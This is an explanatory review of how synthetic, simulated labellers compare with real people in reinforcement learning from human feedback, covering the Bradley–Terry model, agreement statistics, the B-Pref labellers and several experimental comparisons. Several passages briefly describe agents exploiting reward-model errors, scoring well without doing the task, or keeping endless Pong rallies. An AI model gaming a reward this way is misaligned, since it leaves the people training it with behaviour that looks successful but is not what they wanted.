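# Synthetic and real human feedback in reinforcement learning from human feedback

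## What is synthetic feedback, and why do researchers use it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training a computer system on people's judgements of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system called the agent receives a number, the reward, after each action and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to collect more reward over time. Somebody has to write the function that calculates the reward. For a video game, the function can use the score. But nobody knows how to write a good reward function for a robot that clears a table or a chatbot that should be helpful, and an agent trained on a careless one may earn high rewards without doing the task. RLHF replaces this function with a reward model, which is fitted to people's judgements and then scores behaviour in their place. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) scaled the idea up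 to Atari games and simulated robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, and it later became a standard stage in training large language models.

Much RLHF research uses no human feedback. When a benchmark task already has a reward function (its ground-truth reward), a program can compare two behaviours and pick the one that earned more reward. These choices are called synthetic feedback, and they make experiments fast and cheap. But they require a known reward function, and RLHF was invented for tasks that lack one.

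### The training cycle

Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, describe the usual procedure as a cycle. The agent acts, more or less at random at first, and the computer stores what it does. A selection rule then picks a small part of this experience and turns it into queries, which are questions for a labeller, the person who gives feedback. In most queries, the labeller compares two segments (short clips of behaviour) and says which is better. An algorithm fits the reward model to all the answers so far, and the policy trains against the reward model's scores as if they were the real reward. The improved policy behaves differently, which yields new clips for the next round of queries.

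In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the clips lasted one to two seconds. The researchers favoured pairs for which the predictions of several separately trained copies of the reward model differed most. Labellers could pick either clip, call the two equal, or decline to compare them, in which case the pair was discarded. Each answer took three to five seconds on average, and an experiment with people took between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. Labelling took so little time because people judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions and the reward model scored the rest.

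Unlike in ordinary data labelling, the queries in this cycle come from an agent whose behaviour depends on the answers it has already received. Two methods that start from the same point will therefore soon produce queries about different clips. A fixed set of human answers, collected once and shared among laboratories, cannot show which method chooses better queries, so researchers need a source of feedback that can answer whatever queries each method produces.

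The steps are much the same with language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard pipeline. Developers first train the model to imitate answers written by people. Labellers then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model to these comparisons. Finally, they train the language model, now called the policy, to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. A penalty keeps the policy close to the model it started from, because a policy that strays too far may exploit errors in the reward model.

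### From choices to scores

A labeller gives choices, and the policy needs scores. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Write R(A) for the return of segment A, meaning the sum of its rewards. The model assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))).

When the two returns are equal, the probability is one half, and it approaches one as A's return rises further above the other. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

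To fit a reward model, the algorithm substitutes the model's own estimated returns into the formula and adjusts them until the predicted probabilities match the recorded choices as well as possible. The measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy loss. For one query it is

loss = −[y log P(A preferred to B) + (1 − y) log P(B preferred to A)],

where y is 1 if the labeller chose A, 0 if the labeller chose B, and 0.5 for a tie. The total loss is the sum, or the average, over all queries.

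Suppose segment A earns rewards of 3, 1 and 0, for a return of 4, and segment B earns 0, 1 and 2, for a return of 3. An oracle labeller, the simplest kind of simulated labeller, always picks the segment with the higher ground-truth return, which here is A. A simulated labeller that follows the Bradley–Terry formula picks A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or 0.73, and B with probability 0.27. If a reward model predicts exactly these returns, its loss is 0.31 when the label favours A and 1.31 when it favours B.

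In the same example, adding 5 to every reward changes the returns to 19 and 18, but the gap is still 1 and the probability still 0.73. As Liu and colleagues note, pairwise choices identify only differences in reward, not absolute levels. Multiplying every reward by ten, however, widens the gap to 10 and makes the Bradley–Terry labeller practically an oracle. How noisy the labeller is on a given benchmark therefore depends on the scale chosen for the rewards. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, handles this with a "rationality constant" that multiplies the returns before the comparison. When the constant is zero, the labeller chooses between the two options at random with equal probability, and as the constant grows without limit, the labeller becomes the oracle.

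The oracle never errs, but on a single pair it is less informative than a Bradley–Terry labeller. If a Bradley–Terry labeller compares segments A and B a hundred times and chooses B about 27 times, those votes show how close the two segments are. The oracle would choose A all hundred times whether the gap were 0.01 or 1,000. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a labeller's wavering measures closeness. This is reasonable if people waver because two segments are close, but misleading if they waver because they have stopped paying attention.

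Christiano and colleagues recognised part of this difficulty. Under the plain formula, the chance of a wrong answer approaches zero as the gap widens, but people occasionally press the wrong key even on easy queries. The researchers therefore assumed, when fitting the reward model, a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random. In the example, this lowers the predicted probability of A from 0.73 to 0.71, and it caps any prediction at 0.95.

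### Synthetic, AI and human feedback

Feedback is synthetic when a program computes the labels from a known function that fixes the right answer in advance. The program may also add deliberate errors. The function can come from a benchmark, but it doesn't have to. *From Weights to Words* (2026) reports a simulation of 50 synthetic participants, run alongside experiments with real people. Each synthetic participant was given an invented set of preferences and chose between 20 pairs of options according to the Bradley–Terry model. For language models, no benchmark reward for a good answer exists, so researchers sometimes treat an existing reward model's scores as the truth and generate labels from them.

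AI feedback also comes from a machine, so people often confuse it with synthetic feedback. A language model reads two responses and judges which is better, usually following written instructions. There is no ground-truth reward, so if the model prefers the worse answer, its judgment can only be checked against people's opinions. The amount of error in AI feedback is therefore unknown, as it is in human feedback, though the errors are presumably different.

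Feedback from people can also be hard to distinguish from synthetic feedback. In a test with five volunteers, *Residual Reward Models* (2025) printed each clip's cumulative reward above it "as a soft reference" while the volunteers chose between clips. A labeller who just picks the clip with the larger number is doing what a program would do. The term "oracle" adds to the confusion. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) uses it for whoever answers the queries, including people, while most experimental papers use it for a program that is always right.

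### Measuring agreement

Without a ground truth, the nearest thing to a check on labels is whether they agree with one another. Percent agreement is the share of queries on which two labellers give the same answer (inter-labeller agreement), or on which one labeller gives the same answer on two occasions (intra-labeller agreement). It is easy to read and easy to misread, because two people who pay no attention at all will still agree some of the time. Kappa corrects for this:

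kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is the agreement expected if each labeller chose each label at their usual rate but ignored the content. A kappa of 0 means agreement at chance level, and 1 means perfect agreement.

Suppose two labellers compare 100 pairs of clips. Each picks the left clip 50 times, and they agree on 80 pairs. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Two other labellers sort 100 chatbot answers into harmless and harmful. Each calls 90 harmless, and they agree on 84. Chance agreement is now 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11. The second two labellers agree more often, but their kappa is lower because they would agree almost as often if each called 90% of answers harmless at random.

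An oracle labeller has perfect intra-labeller agreement by construction, but the Bradley–Terry labeller in the earlier example, if asked twice about segments A and B, gives the same answer only 61% of the time (0.73 squared plus 0.27 squared). Over a batch of equally close queries, with the better clip on the left half the time, its kappa with itself would be about 0.21. Low agreement among people is therefore not enough to show that they break the model's assumptions, since the queries may just have been hard.

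### Why researchers use it

The first reason researchers use synthetic feedback is that it saves people's time. *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2024) proposes training a reward model in advance on examples of poor behaviour, so that it needs fewer human answers later. Using a simulated labeller, Muslimani and Taylor added the technique to four existing algorithms on nine tasks and ran every combination five times with it and five times without, for a total of 360 training runs. In their study with people, 16 participants completed a total of 19 sessions, each lasting an hour to an hour and a half and covering one run with the technique and one without. Those 38 runs used only two tasks, chosen because they need few answers. At the same pace, the simulated experiments would have taken between 180 and 270 hours of people's time,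 and more in practice, since most of those tasks are harder.

Synthetic feedback is also repeatable. Another laboratory can use the same labeller to test a method that did not exist when the first results came out, and any difference in the results then comes from the method and random variation between runs. With human feedback, the difference may arise because one method had more careful labellers. Lee and colleagues call real human input "prohibitive" for a benchmark because it is too slow.

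Researchers also give a reason unrelated to the cost of human labels. When the labels come from a known reward function, they can score the trained agent against that same function. Lee and colleagues divide the average return of an agent trained on comparisons by that of an agent trained directly on the true reward, so a score of 1 means the two did equally well. When the labels come from people, researchers can't see the reward function the labeller has in mind. If the agent then scores badly on the benchmark, it may have learned badly, or it may have learned well from people who wanted something slightly different. When Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, they had no reward function to score it by, so they could only judge how well the behaviour met the goal and show videos of it.

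### The objection

Kaufmann and colleagues accept most of this. They want synthetic feedback to be a core part of how researchers evaluate RLHF methods because it makes comparisons cheap and systematic, but they object that researchers often use it alone. Synthetic feedback requires a ground-truth reward, which the tasks people use RLHF for don't have. A test that relies entirely on synthetic feedback therefore doesn't match the conditions of real use, where the feedback comes from people.

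Researchers list many features of human feedback that synthetic feedback leaves out. Labellers get tired and distracted, especially online, where nobody can see what else they are doing. They fall into response habits that survey researchers know well, such as agreeing with whatever the question suggests, favouring the first or last option shown, or repeating the same answer to finish sooner. They misunderstand the task, or understand it better after an hour than at the start. They also differ in expertise and motivation, as a researcher labelling clips for her own project does from a crowd worker paid to label them. They find some forms of question harder than others, and may spend seconds on one query and minutes on the next. They contradict themselves, one another, and the researchers who hired them.

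This list consisted more of reasonable suspicions about RLHF than of findings. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledged that the evidence for several items was thin in 2023. They knew of no study that had measured fatigue in reinforcement-learning labellers or the effect of distraction on feedback quality, so they drew on research into surveys and workplaces instead.

Papers that use synthetic feedback commonly compare methods by the number of labels each needs to reach a given performance. Every label takes the same effort for a program to produce, but a person may find one method's questions quick to answer and another's slow and confusing. Researchers need human participants to measure the time labelling takes as well as the number of labels. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) compare learning from ratings of single clips with learning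 from comparisons. They give every method the same number of labels, and point out that a person has to watch two clips to make a comparison but only one to give a rating.

The objection also applies to the tasks themselves, though Kaufmann and colleagues don't take it that far. A benchmark task has a reward function because someone was able to write one, and in the simulated-robot tasks of Christiano and colleagues it is a simple function of positions, distances and velocities. Using human labellers on such a task introduces their mistakes and fatigue, but not the vagueness of a goal like "be helpful", where labellers may disagree because the goal itself is unclear.

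Synthetic feedback can be viable in practical applications as well as for evaluating research, so Kaufmann and colleagues were slightly too strict in limiting it to the latter. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) cites four robotics studies that used synthetic feedback early in training, before fine-tuning with feedback from real people. A rough reward function can be good enough to start training even where it would define the goal poorly.

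### How common the practice is

The best available count comes from a paper by Muslimani and Taylor, who surveyed 45 studies of learning from preferences published between 2012 and 2024. Fewer than half had tested their algorithm on human participants other than the authors. Muslimani and Taylor found the studies, which were conference, journal and workshop papers, through web searches and the citations of two well-known papers. They excluded work available only as preprints, purely theoretical work, and anything on language models or other foundation models.

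Muslimani and Taylor's published list has 22 entries with outside participants and 23 without, so 49% used them. One 2023 paper, by Metcalf and colleagues, appears in both groups. Counting it once leaves 44 papers, of which 21 or 22 used outside participants, so the list supports no figure more precise than "about half". Where the list gives the number of participants, it ranges from 4 to 143, with a median of 19. Only 41% of the studies with outside participants, or nine papers, included non-experts, and none described its participants' backgrounds in enough detail for Muslimani and Taylor's purposes.

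If anything, the count overstates how much the field tests with outside participants, because a paper enters the "yes" column if it tested any outsiders at all, even when nearly all of its results come from a simulated labeller. Papers in the "no" column also have more influence. They introduced the four algorithms that Muslimani and Taylor build on (PEBBLE, SURF, RUNE and MRN), as well as the B-Pref benchmark. A newcomer who compares a method with the usual baselines on the usual benchmark is therefore using tools that were not tested with outside participants in the papers that introduced them.

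Two years later, Kharyal and colleagues, who include Muslimani and Taylor, still cite the same figure for 2012 to 2024 and offer no newer one. They also follow the common pattern in their own paper, using simulated ratings for most experiments and then running a study with eight people. The review by Coroiu and colleagues cannot update the figure because it includes only studies with real participants, but it shows that such studies remain small. Of the 20 robotics papers from 2020 to 2025 that met its criteria, ten had fewer than 25 participants. Coroiu and colleagues classify five as large-scale, but note that even these did not recruit participants from the groups who would eventually work with the robots.

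## Do results from synthetic feedback hold up with real people?

The most direct test is to train the same algorithm twice, once on labels from a program and once on labels from people, and compare the resulting agents. Researchers have done this with simulated robots, Atari games and fixed sets of recorded behaviour. Agents trained on human labels usually score somewhat lower on the benchmark's reward, though on a few tasks they score higher. The gap varies so much between tasks that the average drop is a poor predictor of the result on any one task.

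### The 2017 comparison

Christiano and colleagues compared human and synthetic feedback in their 2017 paper. On eight simulated-robot tasks, they trained agents on either 700 human answers or 350, 700 or 1,400 synthetic answers from an oracle labeller. Depending on the task, the 700 human answers worked about as well as 350 to 700 synthetic ones. On most of the seven Atari games, 5,500 human answers worked as well as or slightly worse than the same number of synthetic answers, and often about as well as 3,300 synthetic answers.

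These figures are rough. Each human result comes from a single run, while the synthetic results are averages of five runs per robot task and three per game. Results also varied more from run to run when training used a learned reward instead of the true one, so one lucky or unlucky run could move a task's result a long way within the range. Because time was short, one author labelled two of the eight robot tasks, Reacher and Cheetah, and an author knows the reward function and the algorithm better than a contractor does. Progress on Hopper, a one-legged robot, was irregular because a contractor departed from the usual labelling schedule.

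The contractors also worked from written rules that approximated the benchmark's reward in plain language. For Hopper, they had to choose the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, and use its height to break ties. For Reacher, an arm that must touch a target, they had to rate staying at a medium distance throughout above being near for a while and far for a while. Christiano and colleagues removed the benchmark's penalty for large torques (twisting forces at the joints) because people can't see torque in a video. The experiment therefore measured how well people apply an explicit rule to things they can see.

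On two tasks, human labels did clearly better than synthetic ones. One was Ant, in which a simulated robot has to move to the right without falling over. The contractors labeled by rules that put standing upright first and speed second. The benchmark's reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it helped the agent less. The advantage on Ant probably came from the contractors' rules, so a program that used the same priorities might have done just as well.

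The other success, the driving game Enduro, owes more to the labellers. The game rewards the player for passing other cars, but an agent that steers at random rarely passes one, so it has little to learn from. Labellers tended to favour any progress towards passing a car. Rewarding intermediate steps like this, known as reward shaping, let the agent outscore even one trained by a comparable algorithm on the game's true reward. But in the game Qbert, the agent trained by people never got past the first level, perhaps because clips of less than two seconds are confusing to watch.

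### Fifty people per query

With one run per task, nobody can separate the effect of human feedback in general from the habits of whoever labelled that run. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, addressed this by putting every query to 50 people. They trained a simulated two-legged walker to stand, walk and run. For each task, they did ten runs with the benchmark's own reward, ten with an oracle's labels and ten with a crowd's labels.

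Every agent trained for 500,000 steps, with ten rounds of feedback from step 10,000 to step 190,000. In each round, the researchers sent the crowd 200 pairs of clips. Participants could choose either clip, call the two equal, or answer "cannot tell". The majority answer became the label. The researchers dropped pairs whose majority answer was "cannot tell" and trained the reward model on 100 of the remaining pairs. Overall, 2,033 people from 46 countries gave about 280,000 answers. The ten human-feedback runs used different random samples of the same crowd's labels, so the spread between them doesn't show how much the result would change with a different crowd.

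Like B-Pref, Metcalf and colleagues scored an agent by its reward as a fraction of what an agent trained on the true reward earned. But they calculated this fraction at each step of training and averaged the results.

For the first 10,000 steps the agents had no information about their task, so they all behaved identically, and the first 200 pairs of clips were the same for every task and both kinds of labeller. The first round therefore isolates the effect of the labels. In later rounds the clips differ too, because agents that receive different labels soon behave differently. The first two columns below show the scores after the first round and another 20,000 steps of training.

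| Task | Oracle labels | Human labels, random pairs | Human labels, highest agreement | Human labels, lowest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Walk | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Run | 0.96 | 1.01 | 1.08 | 0.87 |

Agents trained on the crowd's labels scored higher than those trained on the oracle's on all three tasks, although the crowd's majority answer matched the oracle's on only 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that agents can perform similarly even when their labels don't match closely, and they point to running, where the match was poorest and the scores were closest. But running is weak evidence for this, since nearly every set of labels gives a score close to 1 on that task. This is probably because an agent trained on the true reward has itself barely begun to run after so few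 steps.

Metcalf and colleagues attribute the crowd's early lead to ties. At this stage the walker mostly flails, and many pairs show two equally bad attempts. The crowd called some of these equal. The oracle never did, since two returns are almost never exactly the same. The oracle's labels therefore train a reward model to treat tiny differences in return as firm preferences, whereas a tie label trains it to give the two attempts similar scores. This explanation is plausible, but Metcalf and colleagues did not test it with a simulated labeller that calls close pairs equal. The ties also mean that the match rates understate how closely the crowd and the oracle agreed, because every tie counts as a mismatch.

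### Does it help to keep only the labels people agree on?

People disagreed a lot in the first round. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two labellers, was only about 0.1. To address this, Metcalf and colleagues tried training only on the pairs that people agreed about in the first round. The last two columns of the table show the results.

Choosing the 100 pairs with the highest agreement gave worse results than choosing at random for standing and walking, and only slightly better results for running. Choosing the pairs with the lowest agreement gave the worst results on every task. Agreement therefore gives some indication of quality, but filtering by it probably keeps easy pairs and removes close ones, because people agree most readily when one clip is obviously better. A reward model needs both kinds. If ties between similar clips explain the crowd's early lead, the filter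 may also have removed many of the labels that produced it.

However, the experiment had limited ability to detect a benefit. Only about 30 pairs per task reached even moderate agreement, with a kappa of around 0.5, so the "highest agreement" set was mostly contested pairs. Because only 173 pairs were usable, the top 100 and the bottom 100 shared 27 pairs. Filtering might work better later in training, when people agreed more, but Metcalf and colleagues tried it only on the first round.

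### What happened after the last labels

Agents trained on the crowd's labels scored higher at first, but averaged over the whole period in which labels were arriving, the two kinds of feedback produced almost identical scores. After the last round, the agents trained on human labels fell behind.

| Part of training | Labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 0 to 190,000 | Human | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
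| | Oracle | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Steps 190,000 to 500,000 | Human | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| | Oracle | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| All steps | Human | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| | Oracle | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.53 |

In the later period, the human-trained agents scored 36% lower than the oracle-trained ones at standing and 12% lower at walking and running. Metcalf and colleagues think people are less able to guide an agent once its behaviour is close to the goal, because the clips start to look alike. If so, the last labels should be worse than the earlier ones.

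Their own data give this mixed support. Fleiss' kappa rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last, which fits poorly with the questions becoming harder. Elsewhere in the paper, Metcalf and colleagues infer that choosing became easier, possibly because more pairs contained one clearly better clip. For walking, the crowd did agree less with the oracle in the last two rounds. But agreement rose slightly for standing and running, and standing has by far the largest gap in scores.

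The timing suggests that how the reward model generalises matters more. While labels are still arriving, an agent that finds behaviour that scores well without being good will soon show it in a clip, and labellers can correct it. No labels arrived after step 190,000, so for the remaining 310,000 steps each agent trained against a fixed reward model and tried out behaviour that no labeller had judged. This can go badly even with perfect labels. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their queries at the start of training, their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept up endless rallies.

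Metcalf and colleagues also mention poor generalisation, which they attribute to weak guidance late in training, but labels from any round could have caused it. Something about the human labels must have made a difference, because the oracle-trained agents stopped receiving labels at the same step and kept improving. Carelessness is an unlikely cause, since a vote among 50 people removes most random error. The crowd's ties may have given too little information about small differences, or the crowd may have consistently favoured something other than what the benchmark rewards.

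Training on identical clips throughout would help to show whether the gap comes from the labels or from the clips that the human-trained agents happened to produce. The researchers could take every pair that the crowd labelled, replace the crowd's answers with the oracle's, and train again. The gap would close if the labels caused it and remain if the clips did. Metcalf and colleagues already had the oracle's answers for these pairs, because they used them to calculate the match rates, but they report this kind of comparison only for the first round.

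Metcalf and colleagues conclude that findings from synthetic feedback are likely to carry over to people until the final round. That exception matters because developers want the agent they have at the end of training. Few projects can afford 50 answers per query, and with a kappa near 0.1, one person's answers in the first round would have been far noisier than the majority's. A team with one labeller per query should therefore expect a larger gap than the study found.

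### When a different taste counts as an error

All of these comparisons score the agent by the benchmark's reward, the same function that produced the oracle's labels. This gives synthetic feedback an advantage, because an agent trained by a person who wants something slightly different scores lower even when it learns exactly what that person wants.

Suppose a benchmark gives a walking robot one point per metre, but a labeller also cares about posture and takes off three points for a crouched gait. One agent crouches and covers 10 metres, and another walks upright and covers 8. The benchmark scores them 10 and 8, while the labeller would score them 7 and 8, so feedback from a labeller who never makes a mistake will produce the upright agent. The researchers will then record a 20% shortfall on the benchmark, as they would if the labeller had shared the benchmark's standards but answered carelessly.

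When labellers disagree with the oracle, their agreement with one another can help to show whether they are careless or share a different standard, because careless people also disagree among themselves. A different standard seems the likelier explanation for Metcalf and colleagues' standing task. By the eighth round, most of its pairs had high agreement, more than for walking or running, yet over the course of training its labels matched the oracle least. Perhaps the crowd accepted a posture as standing that the benchmark scores poorly. Nobody has checked, but this would explain why the largest gap appeared on the task that is easiest for the agent to learn.

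The walking task shows how instructions can create such a difference. Metcalf and colleagues noticed that the agent people had trained to walk was running, since both its feet left the ground at once. They had taken their instructions from Christiano and colleagues, who told labellers to put movement to the right first and height second. Those criteria give labellers no reason to prefer a walk to a run.

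Ratings of single clips raise the same problem. In Kharyal and colleagues' study of eight people, participants often gave different ratings to clips with similar returns. A simulated labeller would have rated these clips alike. Some of the difference is surely inconsistency, but participants may also have noticed differences in how the robot moved that the benchmark's reward ignores. Researchers cannot use the return to separate these two causes, and would learn more by asking the same people to compare the finished agents.

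### Recorded behaviour

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and does not act during training. This suits comparisons between labellers because the program and the people can judge the same clips throughout. It avoids the problem in Metcalf and colleagues' later rounds, where the clips and the labels changed together.

In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a method called VOTP with both synthetic and human labels. VOTP starts with about ten labelled pairs of clips. It uses a model trained on videos of human activity to measure how similar other clips are to the labelled ones, and infers labels for thousands more pairs from that similarity. The human labels for the hopper and walker tasks came from an earlier public dataset, and four people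 without a robotics background labelled the four robot-arm tasks. The scores below are normalised returns for the hopper and walker and success rates for the arm.

| Dataset | Program's labels | Human labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-expert | 105.7 | 109.3 | +3.6 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 66.3 | 59.4 | −6.9 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 108.1 | 90.8 | −17.3 |
| Open a door | 84.0 | 85.6 | +1.6 |
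| Open a drawer | 71.2 | 70.4 | −0.8 |
| Slide a plate | 57.6 | 55.9 | −1.7 |
| Sweep into a hole | 57.6 | 56.8 | −0.8 |
| Average | 78.6 | 75.5 | −3.1 |

The average drop of 3.1 points with human labels comes entirely from the two walker datasets. On the other five, human labels did very slightly better on average, and every difference was smaller than the variation between runs of the method. The walker scores may have dropped so much because the method starts with so few labels that one or two unusual answers can affect thousands of inferred labels.

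The average also leaves out a dataset on which synthetic labels failed, and including it would have made the comparison more favourable to human labels. Luu and colleagues wanted to use a program's labels in all their main experiments, but on the hopper's "medium-replay" recordings these labels were ineffective for all the baseline methods, even in large quantities. They used human labels there instead, and VOTP then scored 91.1, slightly above the 87.5 of an agent trained on the true reward. It is unclear why the program's labels failed on this dataset. They are correct by definition, so the problem must be in what a reward model learns from them.

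### Does the ranking of methods change?

For most research, the average drop in score with human labels matters less than whether the drop is the same for every method, because people use synthetic feedback mainly to decide which of several algorithms is best. A 10% drop for every algorithm would leave the ranking unchanged, but if one algorithm's score fell by 5% and another's by 30%, a researcher who relied on synthetic feedback might recommend the wrong one. Checking whether rankings hold requires testing at least two methods with both kinds of label. Christiano and colleagues, Metcalf and colleagues, and Luu and colleagues each made the human comparison with a single method, so their results cannot show whether rankings hold.

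*Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compared its own method, DPPO, with Preference Transformer, which Kim and colleagues had published earlier that year. DPPO trains the policy to act more like the behavior in the preferred clips and less like the behavior in the others, without a reward model. Preference Transformer learns a reward model, and a separate algorithm then trains the policy on that model's scores. An and colleagues tried two such algorithms, IQL and CQL. With 100 to 500 human labels per task, the average scores were as follows.

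| Tasks | DPPO | Preference Transformer with IQL | Preference Transformer with CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated locomotion | 78.8 | 67.8 | 62.2 |
| Robotic hand with a pen | 75.7 | 48.0 | 25.0 |
| Kitchen tasks | 51.0 | 44.1 | 13.2 |

When An and colleagues replaced the human labels with an oracle's, DPPO and the IQL version of Preference Transformer performed much as before, but the CQL version became far worse, even though the oracle's labels were perfect. The change harmed only one of the two versions, although they learn their reward models in the same way and differ only in how they train the policy. The ranking by average score did not change, because the CQL version had already been last. But if it had been slightly ahead with human labels, a synthetic test would have put it last. An and colleagues conclude, as Kim and colleagues had before them, that human and synthetic preferences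 are not interchangeable.

DPPO outscored a rival method in An and colleagues' tests but trailed one in Luu and colleagues', and the source of the labels probably doesn't explain the difference. Both papers used the same four types of hopper and walker recordings. An and colleagues, using human labels, obtained an average of 85.0 for DPPO and 70.2 for Preference Transformer with IQL. Luu and colleagues, using a program's labels on three of the four, obtained 58.7 for DPPO and 65.3 for a simpler method that also learns a reward model and then applies IQL. When An and colleagues tested synthetic labels themselves, DPPO and the IQL version each scored about the same as with human labels. Luu and colleagues gave each method only ten labels, and DPPO may need more data.

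The evidence from Kharyal and colleagues is more favourable to synthetic feedback. Their method, R4, learns from ratings by taking one clip from each rating class and penalising the reward model when it puts them in the wrong order. An older method, rating-based reinforcement learning, pushes the estimated returns of all clips with the same rating towards the same value. With simulated ratings, R4 learned faster or reached higher final returns on all three tasks in the offline test. With 100 ratings from each participant, it also outperformed the older method on both tasks that people rated. On Reacher, where returns are negative and closer to zero is better, R4 averaged −27.7 and the older method −44.6. On Hopper, the averages were 1,410 and 724.

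R4 kept its lead even though the human ratings were much less uniform than the simulated ones, which had equal numbers of clips in every class. People used 4 to 12 classes, and some put only one clip in a class. Kharyal and colleagues also found only a small gap between R4 trained on human ratings and R4 trained on simulated ones. But they ran this offline comparison with both kinds of rating only on Reacher, and seven of the eight participants had a background in computing or artificial intelligence. R4 also beat methods that learn from comparisons on several of six further tasks, but those tests used only simulated feedback.

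The two papers that tested a ranking of methods with both human and synthetic labels were written by the inventors of the winning method, which led by a wide margin on most tasks. Smaller leads are less likely to hold up. On the four hopper and walker datasets, Luu and colleagues report an average of 92.8 for VOTP and 85.4 for its closest rival, Flow-to-Better, with human labels on one dataset and synthetic labels on the other three. Using VOTP's human-label scores on all four lowers its average to 87.7 and cuts its lead over Flow-to-Better's unchanged average from 7.4 points to 2.3. Flow-to-Better might lose just as much with human labels, or it might gain and overtake VOTP, but Luu and colleagues compared human and synthetic labels on all four datasets only for their own method.

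## Can a simulated labeller be made to err as people do?

If people's mistakes can change how methods rank, researchers could program similar mistakes into a simulated labeller and keep the speed of simulation. Lee and colleagues built the B-Pref benchmark around this idea. They consider it unrealistic to test only with perfect labels, so they also measure how well an algorithm performs with several faulty labellers. Later papers have reused these labellers, especially the one that gives wrong answers at random. How well the results apply to human feedback depends on whether the programmed mistakes resemble human ones.

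### The B-Pref labellers

One program plays all the labellers, and it handles each query in up to four steps. If even the better segment's return falls below a skip threshold, the program discards the query, as a person might when neither clip shows anything worth rewarding. If the two returns differ by less than an equality threshold, it calls a tie. Otherwise it picks a segment with probability

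P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(S(A) − S(B)))),

where β is the rationality constant and S is a weighted return. The last reward in the segment has a weight of 1, the one before it a weight of γ, the one before that γ², and so on. Finally, the program reverses its answer with probability ε. With β infinite, γ = 1, ε = 0 and both thresholds at zero, the program is the oracle.

Each faulty labeller changes one of these settings. The last column of the table below shows how each one answers the query from the first section, in which segment A earns 3, 1 and 0 and segment B earns 0, 1 and 2.

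| Labeller | Fault | Setting | Answer on A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | Wavers when returns are close | β = 1 | A, 73% of the time |
| Mistaken | Reverses answers at random | ε = 0.1 | A, 90% of the time |
| Myopic | Gives late rewards more weight | γ = 0.9 | A (3.33 against 2.90) |
| Skipping | Discards pairs of poor segments | Threshold above 0 | A, unless the threshold exceeds 4 |
| Indifferent | Calls close pairs equal | Threshold above 0 | A, unless the threshold exceeds 1 |

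The myopic labeller agrees with the oracle here because three steps are too few for a discount of 0.9 to change its choice. At a discount of 0.5, A scores 1.25 and B scores 2.5, so the labeller picks B. B-Pref's clips are much longer, and in a 50-step clip of a walking robot, a discount of 0.9 puts about 65% of the weight on the last ten steps.

Rewards differ in scale between tasks, so Lee and colleagues set the thresholds at a tenth of the current agent's average reward over a segment's length. The thresholds are therefore lowest when the agent performs worst, and at that stage the indifferent labeller calls two segments equal only if their rewards are very close. Metcalf and colleagues' crowd, by contrast, called some pairs equal at that stage.

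The program can combine faults, though the benchmark tests them one at a time to isolate their effects. Adding a 10% chance of reversal to the stochastic labeller, for example, lowers its probability of choosing A from 0.73 to 0.68.

### What each fault costs

Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms, PEBBLE and an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method, on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both algorithms did fairly well with the oracle and the skipping and indifferent labellers, but often poorly with the stochastic and mistaken ones. On Quadruped, a four-legged robot, ties and skipped queries were more useful than the oracle's perfect labels. This fits Metcalf and colleagues' suggestion that ties helped their crowd outdo the oracle early in training.

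*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports scores for PEBBLE with most of these labellers. The first two rows below show returns and the last two show success rates in per cent, all averaged over five runs.

| Task | Oracle | Indifferent | Skipping | Myopic | 10% reversed | 20% reversed | 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 877 | 931 | 904 | 763 | 749 | 490 | 230 |
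| Quadruped | 620 | 743 | 776 | 623 | 292 | 171 | 125 |
| Press a button | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 22 | 18 |
| Hammer a screw | 37 | 53 | 55 | 48 | 37 | 20 | 16 |

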